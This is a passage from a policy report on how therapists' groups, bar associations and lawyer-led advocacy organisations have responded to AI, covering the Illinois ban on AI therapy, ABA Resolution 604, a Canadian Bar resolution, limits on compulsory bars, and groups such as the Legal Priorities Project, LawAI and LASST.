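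Prinstein went further than his evidence in places. He wrote that almost half of young children were "relying on AI daily", but the next page shows that the figure is for voice assistants. He acknowledged in a footnote that several of his sources were preprints or preliminary data. He argued that decades of research on child development are enough to identify urgent risks, so legislators needn't wait for long-term studies of chatbots. That is a reasonable basis for a simple precaution such as telling children they are talking to a machine, but a weaker one for his larger claim that AI's imitation of expertise threatens democracy and national security.

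On 11 September, between the two hearings, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The APA had asked for an investigation nine months earlier, and its letter may have contributed to the inquiry, but the public record doesn't show that it did. The FTC would not comment on its discussions with the association, as Becker's Behavioral Health reports, and there were other pressures. In June the Consumer Federation of America and its allies had sent a complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the FTC, all state attorneys general and the state licensing boards. The 22 groups that joined the complaint included a health workers' union, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

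Interest in Washington continued to grow. In October, Senators Schiff and Padilla (2025) urged the FTC to broaden its review in *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*. On 6 November, Wright spoke at an FDA advisory meeting on AI devices for mental health. The agency asked its outside experts how it should regulate a hypothetical chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression, and the questions at times left them "speechless", according to RAPS's *Medical groups make recommendations* (2025). The American Medical Association later wrote to congressional groups on AI, as described in its *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*. None of these steps banned chatbots that pose as therapists, and the APA was still requesting a federal ban that November.

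### The social workers' bill in Illinois

The influence of the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) on state law is much better documented. State representative Bob Morgan introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) on 28 January 2025, and the text already included limits on AI. When the Senate passed it by 56 votes to 0 on 22 May, NASW-IL (2025) called the bill its own initiative. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August.

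The state's professional regulator confirmed the claim, which matters because lobbyists often exaggerate their role in a popular law. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) attributes the act to collaboration between the department, legislators and the chapter. The chapter also thanked the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state medical society. Neither announcement mentions the American Psychological Association. The association's advisories cannot have inspired the bill, because both came out after the bill was introduced. Its letter to the FTC preceded the bill by only a few weeks, and Illinois legislators had already held a hearing on AI in health care in 2024.

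Kyle Hillman, the chapter's director of legislative affairs, was its public voice throughout. The chapter chose the name, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, so that the initials would match WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. On a campaign page meant to rally members, NASW-IL cited the death of a 14-year-old boy and warned about chatbots and unlicensed people who practise therapy. It is less clear how many social workers the chapter spoke for. In a May press release, it claimed to represent over 30,000, but by August it put the figure at over 20,000, of whom a little over 5,000 were active members (NASW-IL, 2025).

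### What the Illinois act forbids

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if software records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The regulator can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

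The ban on detecting emotions is so broad that a therapist who used software to flag signs of despair in a client's messages would seem to break it, even if she read every alert herself. The list of licensed professionals also leaves out physicians. The legislators presumably meant to leave psychiatrists under their own licensing law, but the act contains no explanation.

The act is less clear about general-purpose chatbots that comfort people at home. It lists emotional support as a form of therapeutic communication, but only "in a clinical or professional setting", and it exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. NASW-IL nevertheless told its members that chatbots offering "diagnosis, advice, or emotional support" were now clearly within the regulator's reach. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*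 that the act doesn't define words such as "provide" and "advertise". A company might therefore stay outside the law by calling its product a companion, and users in distress would continue to confide in it.

Other states have focused on how AI is presented. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which the governor signed in June 2025, bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. The APA wants something similar from Congress.

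### Why Illinois acted in six months

The social workers used Setzer's death to make the danger concrete. Legislators could picture a boy and his mother, while nobody can picture the victims of a future loss of control over AI. But his death does not fully explain a law about therapists, since at least part of his case concerned a romance with a chatbot.

Therapists could also speak from their own expertise, because they know what a good response to a suicidal patient looks like and can recognise a bad one in a transcript. The physicians who called for a moratorium on self-improving AI, by contrast, had to rely on computer scientists for their central argument.

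The existing system of licences was probably decisive. Illinois already licensed therapists and had a department to discipline them, so the sponsors only had to extend a familiar rule. One legislator compared the chatbots to someone with no medical training diagnosing a patient's stomach pain (Illinois House Democrats, *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill*, 2025). Legislators didn't need a view on how intelligent AI might become. The national campaign could point to the same victims and had at least as much expertise, but the states license therapists, so Congress had no such law to extend. The comparison between Illinois and Congress is imperfect, because Congress is slow on most subjects.

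### Therapists' jobs and patients' access to help

One objection to the act is that it protects therapists from competition, which its supporters hardly hid. The regulator's announcement lists the jobs of "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" among the things the law protects, and NASW-IL called it "a win for our profession". The act also excludes human competitors. According to NASW-IL, people could previously offer similar services without a licence if they avoided protected titles such as "counselor". Now a life coach who gives therapeutic advice needs a licence too. In Abbott's terms, the social workers used public alarm about chatbots to strengthen their jurisdiction against unlicensed human practitioners.

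This protection may have drawbacks for patients. The Center Square, a news service, reported before the signing that the bill could restrict access to therapy that uses AI. Many Americans can't find or afford a therapist and may get no help without a chatbot. The American Psychological Association panel also accepts that chatbots may be the only private outlet for some young people in unsafe homes.

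Hillman replied that AI filling the therapist shortage is "a dangerous myth" because therapy requires human connection and accountability, but this assumes the point in dispute. Morgan replied more modestly that people in Illinois would still have relaxation and calming apps. The APA panel argued that governments should train and pay more therapists instead of treating unregulated chatbots as a substitute. This would help, but training takes years, which is too long for people who are in distress now.

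Trials could settle part of the argument. The panel wants researchers to move beyond waiting-list comparisons and test chatbots against established treatment, which is the right test of whether AI can replace a therapist. But the waiting list is the realistic comparison for people who have no therapist, because a chatbot could be better than no treatment even if it is worse than a clinician.

The two professions would respond differently if trials showed that a therapy chatbot was safe and effective. The APA's position allows for such tools, and Wright told Mashable that the association wanted to get people "access to the right products". The Illinois act has no exception for a chatbot that passes such trials, so legislators would have to amend it, probably against the wishes of the chapter that named it.

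## Bar associations and their resolutions on AI

On 6 February 2023, two years before Illinois legislators took up the social workers' bill, the House of Delegates of the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted guidelines for AI in Resolution 604. The resolution urges developers to keep AI under human control, answer for the harm it causes and record how they designed it. The vote came about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and six weeks before the pause letter. Bar associations have since written mostly about lawyers' own use of AI.

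### How Resolution 604 reached the House

The resolution came from the ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force. Its co-chairs were Claudia Rast, of the law firm Butzel Long, and Maureen Kelly, of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, according to the Federalist Society's *ABA Adopts Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*. Lucy Thomson, a delegate from the District of Columbia and a founding member of the task force, presented the resolution. She told the House that AI experts from across the association had worked on it for a year, as the ABA Journal's *ABA House adopts 3 guidelines to improve use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reports.

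The sponsors of the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) did much of their persuading before the meeting. The form attached to the resolution shows that four other ABA bodies voted to co-sponsor it between 16 November and 20 December 2022: the sections for antitrust, for tort and insurance practice, and for science and technology law, and the committee on law and national security. The task force also referred the draft to other sections, including those for litigators and business lawyers. The form lists no minority views.

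Al Harvey, a delegate from the Senior Lawyers Division, argued that the ABA needed a policy to have "a seat at the table" while legislators drafted AI laws, according to the Federalist Society's *ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. His argument would have supported almost any policy on AI. The 591-member House approved the resolution, but the published text gives no vote count.

Sponsors also had to state which of the ABA's four goals the resolution advanced. They chose the rule of law, explaining in one sentence that the resolution would help mitigate the risks of AI and make its use more trustworthy. The sentence doesn't mention courts, rights or legislation. If a justification this brief is enough, the four goals would be less of an obstacle to a resolution on human extinction than they appear.

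### Human control, accountability and traceability

Resolution 604 defines "developers" as those who build, integrate, supply or operate AI systems. Suppose a landlord uses a program to screen applicants for a flat, and it wrongly rejects a woman with a good record. The three demands would apply to her case as follows.

1. Human control: the companies that make and run the program should ensure that it is subject to "human authority, oversight, and control". Somebody should therefore be able to check the rejection and reverse it.
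2. Accountability: the people and organisations responsible should answer for any legal injury, so the landlord could not blame the algorithm. The ABA's accompanying report gives the legal reason. A court can hear a claim against a person or a corporation, but software is property, and nobody can sue property for damages in this way.
3. Traceability: the developer should have documented its key decisions about data, design and risk. The woman's lawyer could then find out whether, for example, the developer had trained the program on biased records.

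Two qualifications weaken these demands. An organisation is not accountable if it has taken "reasonable measures" to prevent the harm, a test that resembles the ordinary law of negligence. If the landlord and the developer had both tested the program carefully, the woman might get nothing. Developers may also protect their intellectual property when they document their decisions, and a company could use that clause to withhold the records she needs.

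The resolution also urges Congress, federal agencies and the states to write the guidelines into law, though the ABA cannot compel them to. The resolution's sponsors planned to send the text to legislators and AI company executives, and to encourage the ABA to cite it in court briefs. They expected no cost to the association.

The resolution mainly addresses wider social harm. The ABA's report discusses software that decides who gets a job, a loan or bail, and it describes a recruitment program that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women. The report mentions autonomous weapons only briefly and does not mention superintelligence. Yet the resolution's first demand has no exception for very capable systems. A company that built an AI system it could not shut down would plainly fail to meet that demand, and an ABA lobbyist could cite the demand to support a law requiring companies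 to prove they can keep control of their systems.

The other two demands would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because they mostly take effect after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only up to the amount they can pay, and no company could pay compensation for millions of deaths. Records of design decisions can help investigators prevent a second accident only if people survive the first.

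### The task force and its two reports

After her work on Resolution 604, Thomson and a colleague, Laura Possessky, discussed an association-wide group with Mary Smith, the ABA's incoming president, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*. Smith asked them to consider whether the ABA should have a task force on AI, and they spent several months planning it with her. Smith created the Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence in August 2023, and Thomson became its chair.

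The first report of the American Bar Association (ABA) task force, *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024), covers confidentiality, courts, legal education, insurance and much else. By then the task force had 50 experts, including Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security. One adviser, Daniel Ho of Stanford, reported that AI products for lawyers had invented information in 17 to 33 per cent of answers to a set of difficult test questions. In the task force's survey, 55 per cent of law schools offered classes on AI, but only 29 deans and faculty members responded, and the ABA approves 196 schools.

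According to a notice in the report, neither the ABA's board nor its House of Delegates had approved the report's views, so Resolution 604 remained the ABA's policy on developers.

The second and final report came out in December 2025. According to Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025), the report's main concerns included junior lawyers losing their skills, deepfake evidence in court, and law firms lacking technical knowledge. LawSites' *ABA Task Force* (2025) describes a change of emphasis since the first year, from whether lawyers should use AI to how they should supervise it.

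The final pages of the second report come closer to discussing catastrophic AI risk than any other bar document described here. According to LawSites, several contributors warned that legal institutions could be unprepared for a sudden advance to human-level or superhuman AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. They worried that governance would fall behind the technology, a problem lawyers can help address. But they wrote as individuals, and the House did not turn their warning into a resolution.

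The task force has finished its work, and the ABA's Center for Innovation has taken over its recommendations. The association's lobbyists describe its other activities in the ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*. In 2024 the task force helped run a "crash course" on AI for members of Congress and their staff, and in 2025 it joined a webinar for congressional offices on deepfakes. The ABA's House of Delegates also adopted a policy in 2025 against copying people's voices and faces without permission, and the ABA now supports the No Fakes Act, a bill on the subject. The lobbyists do not attribute any law or company decision to Resolution 604.

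### The president and the zombie apocalypse

Mary Smith also wrote to members about AI in the ABA's magazine. The full title of her letter, *AI and the Legal Landscape*, includes the phrase "Do not fear a zombie apocalypse". She took the image from a Thomson Reuters survey that asked professionals to imagine a time traveller from 2033 telling them that AI had become ubiquitous in their profession. One in ten compared the news to a zombie apocalypse, while more were "cautiously positive", the attitude Smith recommended. She was not replying to people who warn of human extinction, though the title could easily be read that way.

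In her letter, the president of the American Bar Association (ABA) discusses invented citations, client confidentiality and whether AI will replace lawyers. She takes no position on whether advanced AI could kill people. A journalist who quoted only the letter's title would attribute to the ABA a view on extinction that she did not express.

### How a Canadian resolution becomes a work programme

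The Canadian Bar Association (CBA) passed the resolution *AI's Impact on the Legal Profession* at its annual meeting in Ottawa on 26 February 2026. Unlike Resolution 604, which sets out what developers should do, it commits the CBA itself to four tasks: setting up a working group; consulting judges, regulators and technology companies; writing practical guidance; and advocating "clear, principled AI governance". The text limits the last task to uses of AI in the legal profession.

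The resolution refers three times to the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal work done without a licence, in this case by software. Abbott's theory predicts this defence of jurisdiction. The defence also has a public purpose, since a client who follows a chatbot's bad advice may lose a case and have nobody to hold responsible.

The Canadian Bar Association's Privacy and Access Law Section moved the resolution and had to complete a background paper for it. The association asks movers to name people who can help carry out the resolution, estimate its cost, set a timetable and explain how to judge whether it worked. The section proposed the following schedule. The dates in the right-hand column were added for this report, on the assumption that the first month began with the vote.

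| Months | Work | Approximate end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Write terms of reference, recruit members from sections and committees, survey the present position | June 2026 |
| 4–8 | Consult outsiders, review existing guidance, set priorities | October 2026 |
| 8–12 | Draft guidance, a competency framework and a plan for advocacy | February 2027 |
| 12–18 and after | Publish the guidance, monitor its use, assess its effect | August 2027 onwards |

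The section said that existing budgets could cover staff time for advocacy, such as meetings with regulators, and that volunteers could do related work in their own sections. The working group would ask for more money later if it needed consultants or specialist help. Deferring the request makes a resolution easier to pass, because delegates don't have to approve a large sum at once, but it leaves the most expensive work without secure funding.

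The paper acknowledges that volunteers may tire, the technology may change faster than the guidance, and interest may fade after the first publications. The section's remedies include modest demands on volunteers' time, guidance based on principles, and regular reviews. Its measures of success are weaker because they count meetings, published documents, use of the guidance, and submissions to regulators. The working group could meet every target without showing that fewer lawyers had disclosed confidential client information or cited invented cases in court filings.

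Supporters of a resolution on superintelligence would have to complete the same form. They could easily name a working group and propose a consultation. Explaining what the association would have achieved after 18 months would be much harder, because it can make a submission to the government but has no power to bring about an international agreement.

### The International Bar Association's report

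The International Bar Association (IBA) began its work on AI in 2023. Its president at the time, Almudena Arpón de Mendívil, announced the project in Paris, as she recalled in the IBA's *Showcase session* (2024). The project produced the IBA's *The Future Is Now* (2024), a report on AI and the legal profession prepared with the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

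The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, reported a call for lawyers to help lead efforts to govern AI for the benefit of humanity. This goal is more ambitious than the CBA's, but the Gazette stresses that lawyers must keep up with technology to maintain the quality of legal practice.

The report launched a discussion at the IBA's annual conference, and the magazine described it as the first from a larger investigation. Its effect on lawyers' behaviour is less clear. In February 2025 another IBA body, the Future of Legal Services Commission, published research showing that many lawyers regarded AI as "next year's problem", according to the International Bar Association's *AI requires greater attention from the legal sector* (2025). The commission did the research between May and July 2024, before the report appeared, so the findings cannot show whether the report had any effect.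 They suggest, though, why a bar leader might hesitate to raise superintelligence with members who were putting off dealing with even the AI already on sale.

### No bar position on catastrophic AI risk

| Text | Who decided | Whom it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Resolution 604, 2023 | House of Delegates | Developers, legislators and regulators | Wider social harm |
| ABA task force reports, 2024 and 2025 | Task force and contributors | Lawyers, judges and law schools | Risk in professional practice; also disinformation and fraud |
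| IBA report, 2024 | IBA, with an outside partner | Lawyers worldwide | Risk in professional practice |
| CBA resolution, 2026 | Annual meeting | The association itself | Risk in professional practice |

Two general web searches found no bar association or law society that had taken a position on catastrophic AI risk or superintelligence, and the ABA and CBA resolutions contain no such position. A search this small could have missed a local bar, or a law society that publishes in a language other than English. The evidence is better for the ABA, because its lobbyists' summary of its AI policies lists human oversight, digital replicas and the abuse of students through technology, but not catastrophic risk.

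### Keller and the limits on compulsory bars

Some American bar associations could not freely campaign on superintelligence even if most of their members wanted to. In roughly thirty states, lawyers must join the state bar and pay its dues to practise. Members of California's compulsory bar sued because it had spent their dues on political causes they opposed. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the United States Supreme Court held that a compulsory bar may spend objecting members' dues only on activities reasonably related to regulating the profession or improving the quality of legal services. Making objecting lawyers pay for other political activity violates the First Amendment, which protects people from having to fund opinions they reject.

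Suppose a compulsory bar with 20,000 members spent $100,000 in dues, or $5 per member, lobbying senators for a treaty to ban superintelligence. A lawyer who thought the treaty foolish could object. The small sum would not defeat her claim, because the constitutional problem is that she was forced to contribute.

The bar would then have to connect the treaty to one of the two permitted purposes. A ban on superintelligence does not regulate lawyers. The bar might argue that legal services would end if humanity did. But the same is true of nuclear war, and the Court gave a campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze as an example of what compulsory dues may not fund.

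Less ambitious work on AI would be safer. The bar could use dues to write an ethics rule on chatbots or discipline a lawyer who cited invented cases in a filing. It could probably also teach members about the law of AI treaties, since better-trained lawyers give better advice. A bill to make AI developers liable for catastrophes would be a harder case because, although it concerns courts and legal claims, its main purpose would be to change how companies behave.

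*Keller* restricts the use of objectors' money, so a compulsory bar might pay for the treaty campaign from voluntary donations or refund the objectors' share. That may not be enough in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where the federal appeals court ruled in *McDonald v. Longley* (2021) that Texas could not force lawyers to belong to a bar that lobbied on matters unrelated to regulating the profession or improving legal services. Supporters in those states would do better to campaign without the compulsory bar.

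The ABA is freer because its membership and dues are voluntary. According to the American Bar Association's *ABA House adopts host of new policies* (2023), on the day the House adopted Resolution 604, delegates also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, called for limits on guns at universities and supported adding a protocol on wildlife crime to a United Nations convention. The House's support for the wildlife protocol suggests that it could also support an international agreement on superintelligence.

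*Keller* does not bind the ABA, but the ABA can still face political retaliation or lose members. According to Best Law Firms' *ABA Takes Aim at Trump Policies on Law Firms and Immigration*, an executive order by President Trump in April 2025 threatened the ABA's role as the accreditor of law schools. The House responded that summer with resolutions against the administration's treatment of law firms. The article calls these largely symbolic, though they allowed the ABA's leaders to consider going to court. Delegates might reasonably prefer to reserve such fights for threats to lawyers themselves. Lawyers who put catastrophic AI risk first have formed their own organisations.

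## Lawyers who work on catastrophic AI risk outside the bar associations

In 2020, students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a non-profit that aimed to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters through law. The founders did not have to persuade delegates or, as a compulsory state bar must, avoid misspending the dues of members who object. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, spent three years studying the project and the people around it for *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the first empirical study of lawyers doing this work. He called them "existential advocates" because they had no name for themselves.

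### Bliss's study from the inside

For five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss sat in on 59 of LPP's online meetings and read its internal documents. He also interviewed 53 people, attended more than 20 conferences and workshops, and followed the field's newsletters and forums. The interviewees included LPP's staff and summer fellows, as well as legal and political advocates from elsewhere. Together, the 53 interviewees worked full-time for 18 organisations.

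Bliss's method, ethnography, requires a researcher to join the group under study, and he joined more fully than most ethnographers do. He came to contribute to LPP's discussions of strategy, presented early findings to its team and invited participants to comment on a draft. He also agrees with them that the risk matters. He discloses both his involvement and his agreement, and they are reasons to trust his praise for the group's warmth and openness less than his account of its arguments, which he supports with quotations and internal reports.

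Many participants entered the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of time and money do the most good. Some said they had been disappointed by how little academia, legal practice and government relied on evidence. One, who had protested for criminal justice reform and other left-wing causes, found that this activism lacked a "focus on reasoning". Effective altruists came to see legal work as useful only later. One participant summed up their old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless", and they used to advise law students to take highly paid jobs and give the money away.

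### Choosing a cause before a client

Bliss's participants started by comparing causes by how many people a problem affects and how badly, how few others are working on it, and whether anyone can do much about it. Most public-interest lawyers start instead from a community or an injustice they care about. LPP first concentrated on engineered pandemics because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible. Its members thought AI was at least as neglected but harder to influence, and they moved to AI when governments began to consider regulating it.

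They chose their methods in a similar way, working backwards from the goal and asking what would happen if they did nothing. Before commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, for example, they debated at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time.

LPP spent its first year building a research agenda and a network of young lawyers, and its second advising on legislation. It then hired a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to plan lawsuits, but that team soon turned towards advising on legislation too. Bliss credits the wider field with a leading role in many recent government measures on AI, but he withholds most details to protect confidentiality, so readers cannot check this claim.

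Success would be hard to verify even with full records. One participant said cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe from 15 to 10 per cent would be a major win. Nobody could observe that change, because in most cases the outcome would be the same either way.

### Who the client is

Lawyers normally take instructions from a client, but Bliss's participants saw their main constituency as people who may live in the future. One participant said these people "don't get to chime in because: no time travel".

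A lawsuit still needs a living plaintiff, whose wishes can conflict with the lawyer's aims. Suppose a lawyer sues a laboratory over dangerous virus research on behalf of a woman who lives next door, and the laboratory offers her a large sum to drop the case. She wants the money, but the lawyer wants a judgment that other laboratories would have to respect. Under American professional rules, the decision to settle is hers, however many future lives the lawyer thinks are at stake. LPP's members expected such conflicts, and one of its internal reports warned against repeating civil rights cases in which lawyers had overridden their plaintiffs' wishes.

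The lawyers found it harder to say what they owed to people who do not yet exist. At one meeting Bliss suggested the label "astronomical value accountability", referring to the enormous number of people who might one day live. The group rejected it, partly because it implied that the far future matters more than anything else, which most doubted. Some said they did not represent future generations at all, because they could never hear from them.

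Their best answer was to assume only that future people will want to survive, meet their basic needs and make their own choices. This works well for extinction, which would take away all three. It helps less when precautions would harm people today, for example by delaying a medicine that AI might help to discover. One participant thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people now alive, because they give too little weight to unlikely and distant harms. But future people cannot be consulted, so a lawyer who sets aside the values of living people is accountable only to her own judgement. Most participants did feel accountable to living people, and some kept a useful check on themselves by remembering that the $5,000 they might spend on an event could save a child's life.

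Courts have given this kind of advocacy a mixed reception. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law, citing a duty of care towards future generations. In the United States, a federal appeals court dismissed *Juliana v. United States* in 2020 because it could not give the 21 young plaintiffs a remedy. A suit over a future AI catastrophe would probably meet the same objection.

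Lawyers who sue over harm that AI has already done have a client who can instruct them and be awarded damages. According to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, in 2024 the group filed the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, on behalf of Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer.

### What 53 interviews can show

Bliss wanted to develop a theory from what he saw rather than test one. He provides good evidence of how a small, close group reasoned and where its members disagreed. Because he looked for people already working on catastrophic AI risk, his evidence cannot show how many lawyers worry about it. Most of his participants were involved in both law and effective altruism, so it is also impossible to tell from his evidence which habits came from which group. People who tried this work and gave it up would have been harder for him to find.

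The field has also changed since Bliss observed it. His five months at LPP ended before ChatGPT was released. By his account, LPP was then the only legal organisation focused on existential risk. It has since changed its name and dropped every subject except AI, and other lawyers have taken disputes about AI to state officials and the courts. In his curriculum vitae, Bliss (2024) listed a forthcoming book, *Against Extinction*, on the wider AI safety movement.

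### The Institute for Law & AI

The Legal Priorities Project is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington and Cambridge, England. Its director, Christoph Winter, teaches law at Cambridge, and its research director, Cullen O'Keefe, used to lead a policy team at OpenAI. One team works on American policy, another on the European Union's AI Act, and a third on longer-term ideas.

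The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the institute (LawAI) to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School and gives its aims as reducing existential risk and helping future generations to flourish. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* mentions neither the group nor these aims. It describes the mission as "security, welfare, and the rule of law" and stresses that the institute works across party lines. The aims may have changed, or LawAI may only be describing them differently. Bliss's participants told him that policymakers disliked the vocabulary of effective altruism and that they had learned to speak "a different dialect" with them. LawAI also does not name its funders in this account, which is a weakness in an organisation that advises governments and companies and presents itself as independent.

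One of LawAI's main ideas is "law-following AI", the proposal that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. Its effect so far has been academic, and the barrister Martin Radzaj lists it as one of two budding fields of research in *What lawyers can do for AI safety* (2026). LawAI claims a larger effect in Europe, where it says its work on the AI Act "has significantly shaped regulatory implementation", but it does not identify a rule that changed because of its advice.

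### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) in 2024. LASST works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, through American courts and public advocacy. It asks the public for donations.

In April 2025 Whitmer and two co-authors wrote an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's plan to move control of its technology from a non-profit to a for-profit company. They appealed to these officials because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's founding documents commit the non-profit to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The officials needed to decide only whether a charity was abandoning its stated purpose, not whether AGI could cause a catastrophe. More than 30 people signed,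 including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. In a follow-up letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), the campaigners said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had disclosed too little for them to be sure. Their first letter may have contributed to the change, but a separate group of non-profits had also petitioned California's attorney general. OpenAI (2025) replied that the group's positions "lack both factual and legal grounding". Whitmer later credited the two attorneys general with rejecting the original plan, though he thought the public had still lost something important in the final arrangement.

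In July 2026 LASST filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, a case listed in the Knight Institute's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their AI systems. A trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. LASST and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups filed as *amici curiae*, who offer a court arguments without being parties to the case. According to *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), by the privacy group S.T.O.P., they asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal. S.T.O.P. reports no ruling on the appeal.

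The company objects on free speech grounds to publishing a summary of its training data. Such a summary will not prevent a catastrophe, but a broad ruling for the company could weaken other laws that require AI companies to publish information. In its press release, LASST connects the case to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The brief therefore defends a legal basis that those laws also need.

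LASST also helps AI company employees who report dangers. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, the help can cover legal advice and court costs before and after a disclosure, and whistleblowers do not have to prove financial hardship to receive it.

### From a student group to a paid post

Both organisations recruit lawyers one at a time, and a law student might go through these steps:

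1. She hears about the subject at university. Whitmer spoke at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in a series co-sponsored by a student AI safety group and the law school's AI law association, with lunch provided.
2. She joins a reading group or a course. An LPP member led an eleven-week fellowship for around 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous" beside poverty and corruption, but in his survey at the end they rated it the most deserving cause. (Students may tell a teacher what he hopes to hear, but several did go on to positions in the field.)
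3. She wins a short research fellowship at LawAI, where she works with specialists and meets possible employers.
4. She takes a one-year post. LawAI's *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)* offers $100,000 to $121,000, or up to $154,000 for senior scholars, and describes the programme as support for their careers.
5. She moves to a longer-term job. LawAI's former fellows work in the American government, the European Union's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and AI companies.

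Effective altruist networks mattered most early on. They supplied the group where LPP began, the method its members used, and many of the conferences and forums where they met. They also brought money into the wider field. Bliss estimates that donors had committed over $10 billion to effective altruism as a whole, which included existential risk among several causes. Depending on this money was risky. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk, was convicted of fraud, and funding fell sharply.

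Experienced lawyers can also enter the field by working for LASST. In a copy of one of its job advertisements, LASST asks for a licence and three years of court-focused experience, and treats earlier work on AI safety as an advantage, not a requirement. But it also asks for a "JD from a top law school" (the JD is the standard American law degree).

### The case against a narrow field

Critics object that this kind of recruitment produces a group with similar backgrounds and blind spots. Bliss describes the community as disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities. A 2020 survey he cites found that about 70 per cent of effective altruists were men and 76 per cent identified only as white, though it did not report separately on the lawyers he studied. He suggests that comfortable people may find it easier to look past present suffering to future dangers. Participants told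 him that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk because they distrusted the rich countries these ideas came from and had more urgent problems at home.

Participants could reply that LPP was unusually international, with members trained in law on several continents, and that it supported programmes such as the one in Nairobi. Many also cared about poverty and gave money to relieve it. Some defended a small group of experts on principle. They argued that a mass movement needs anger, loyalty and a clear enemy, which would make it harder to admit uncertainty or change course.

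That defence explains why the group is small but not why its members should be alike. Recruiting through reading groups also selects for agreement, since students unconvinced by the basic argument are likely to leave before anyone offers them a job. The well-paid posts do help people who could not afford to work unpaid because they lack family money. LASST could widen its field of candidates at no cost by dropping the words "from a top law school", because a lawyer's record in court is better evidence of skill than where she studied.

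### Radzaj's appeal to other lawyers

Radzaj, who has worked in litigation and human rights for over a decade, wants to bring many more lawyers into work on catastrophic AI risk. In July 2026 he wrote that "the current bottleneck is political will, not research", and that lawyers know how to build that will because they have access to legislators, judges and the media.

He also explains why so few have joined. Colleagues are tired of AI news, which he blames largely on the constant promotion of new apps and "solutions", and newcomers struggle to find what matters among so much information. He sorts the information into four groups: the underlying technology, the tools built on it, the effects on society, and safety. A lawyer who is tired of hearing about drafting software can then ignore the tools and still follow safety. He also lists many starting points, from children's safety and copyright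 to autonomous weapons. The list may attract people with different interests, but a lawyer who joins to work on copyright may never work on catastrophic risk.

### Whether access is what lawyers add

Radzaj's claim about access is weakest for judges, because a lawyer can raise superintelligence with a judge only through a case. She must represent a party or get permission to file as an outsider, and the court will consider only the legal questions before it. LASST, for example, could address the appeals court because xAI had sued over training data.

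Lawyers have an advantage with legislators, many of whom are also lawyers, but those legislators may not share their concern about AI. In *Michele Neitz*, a Future of Life Institute profile, the University of San Francisco law professor says that many attorneys have little sense of AI's large-scale risks because their profession has treated it mainly as a tool for research and writing. She worries that the same is true of officials with legal training. Bliss's participants had met policymakers and found them overwhelmed by immediate demands. One participant guessed that 99.5 per cent of policymakers did not seriously believe humans could go extinct within a century.

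These accounts support Radzaj's view that political will is scarce, but they suggest that more meetings will not create it. In a comment on *Shift resources to advocacy now*, someone who had talked to Republican congressional staff in 2025 recalled that the staff were open to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting for the Trump administration's position. If this one person's impression is right, those staff needed a signal from their party more than another conversation with a lawyer.

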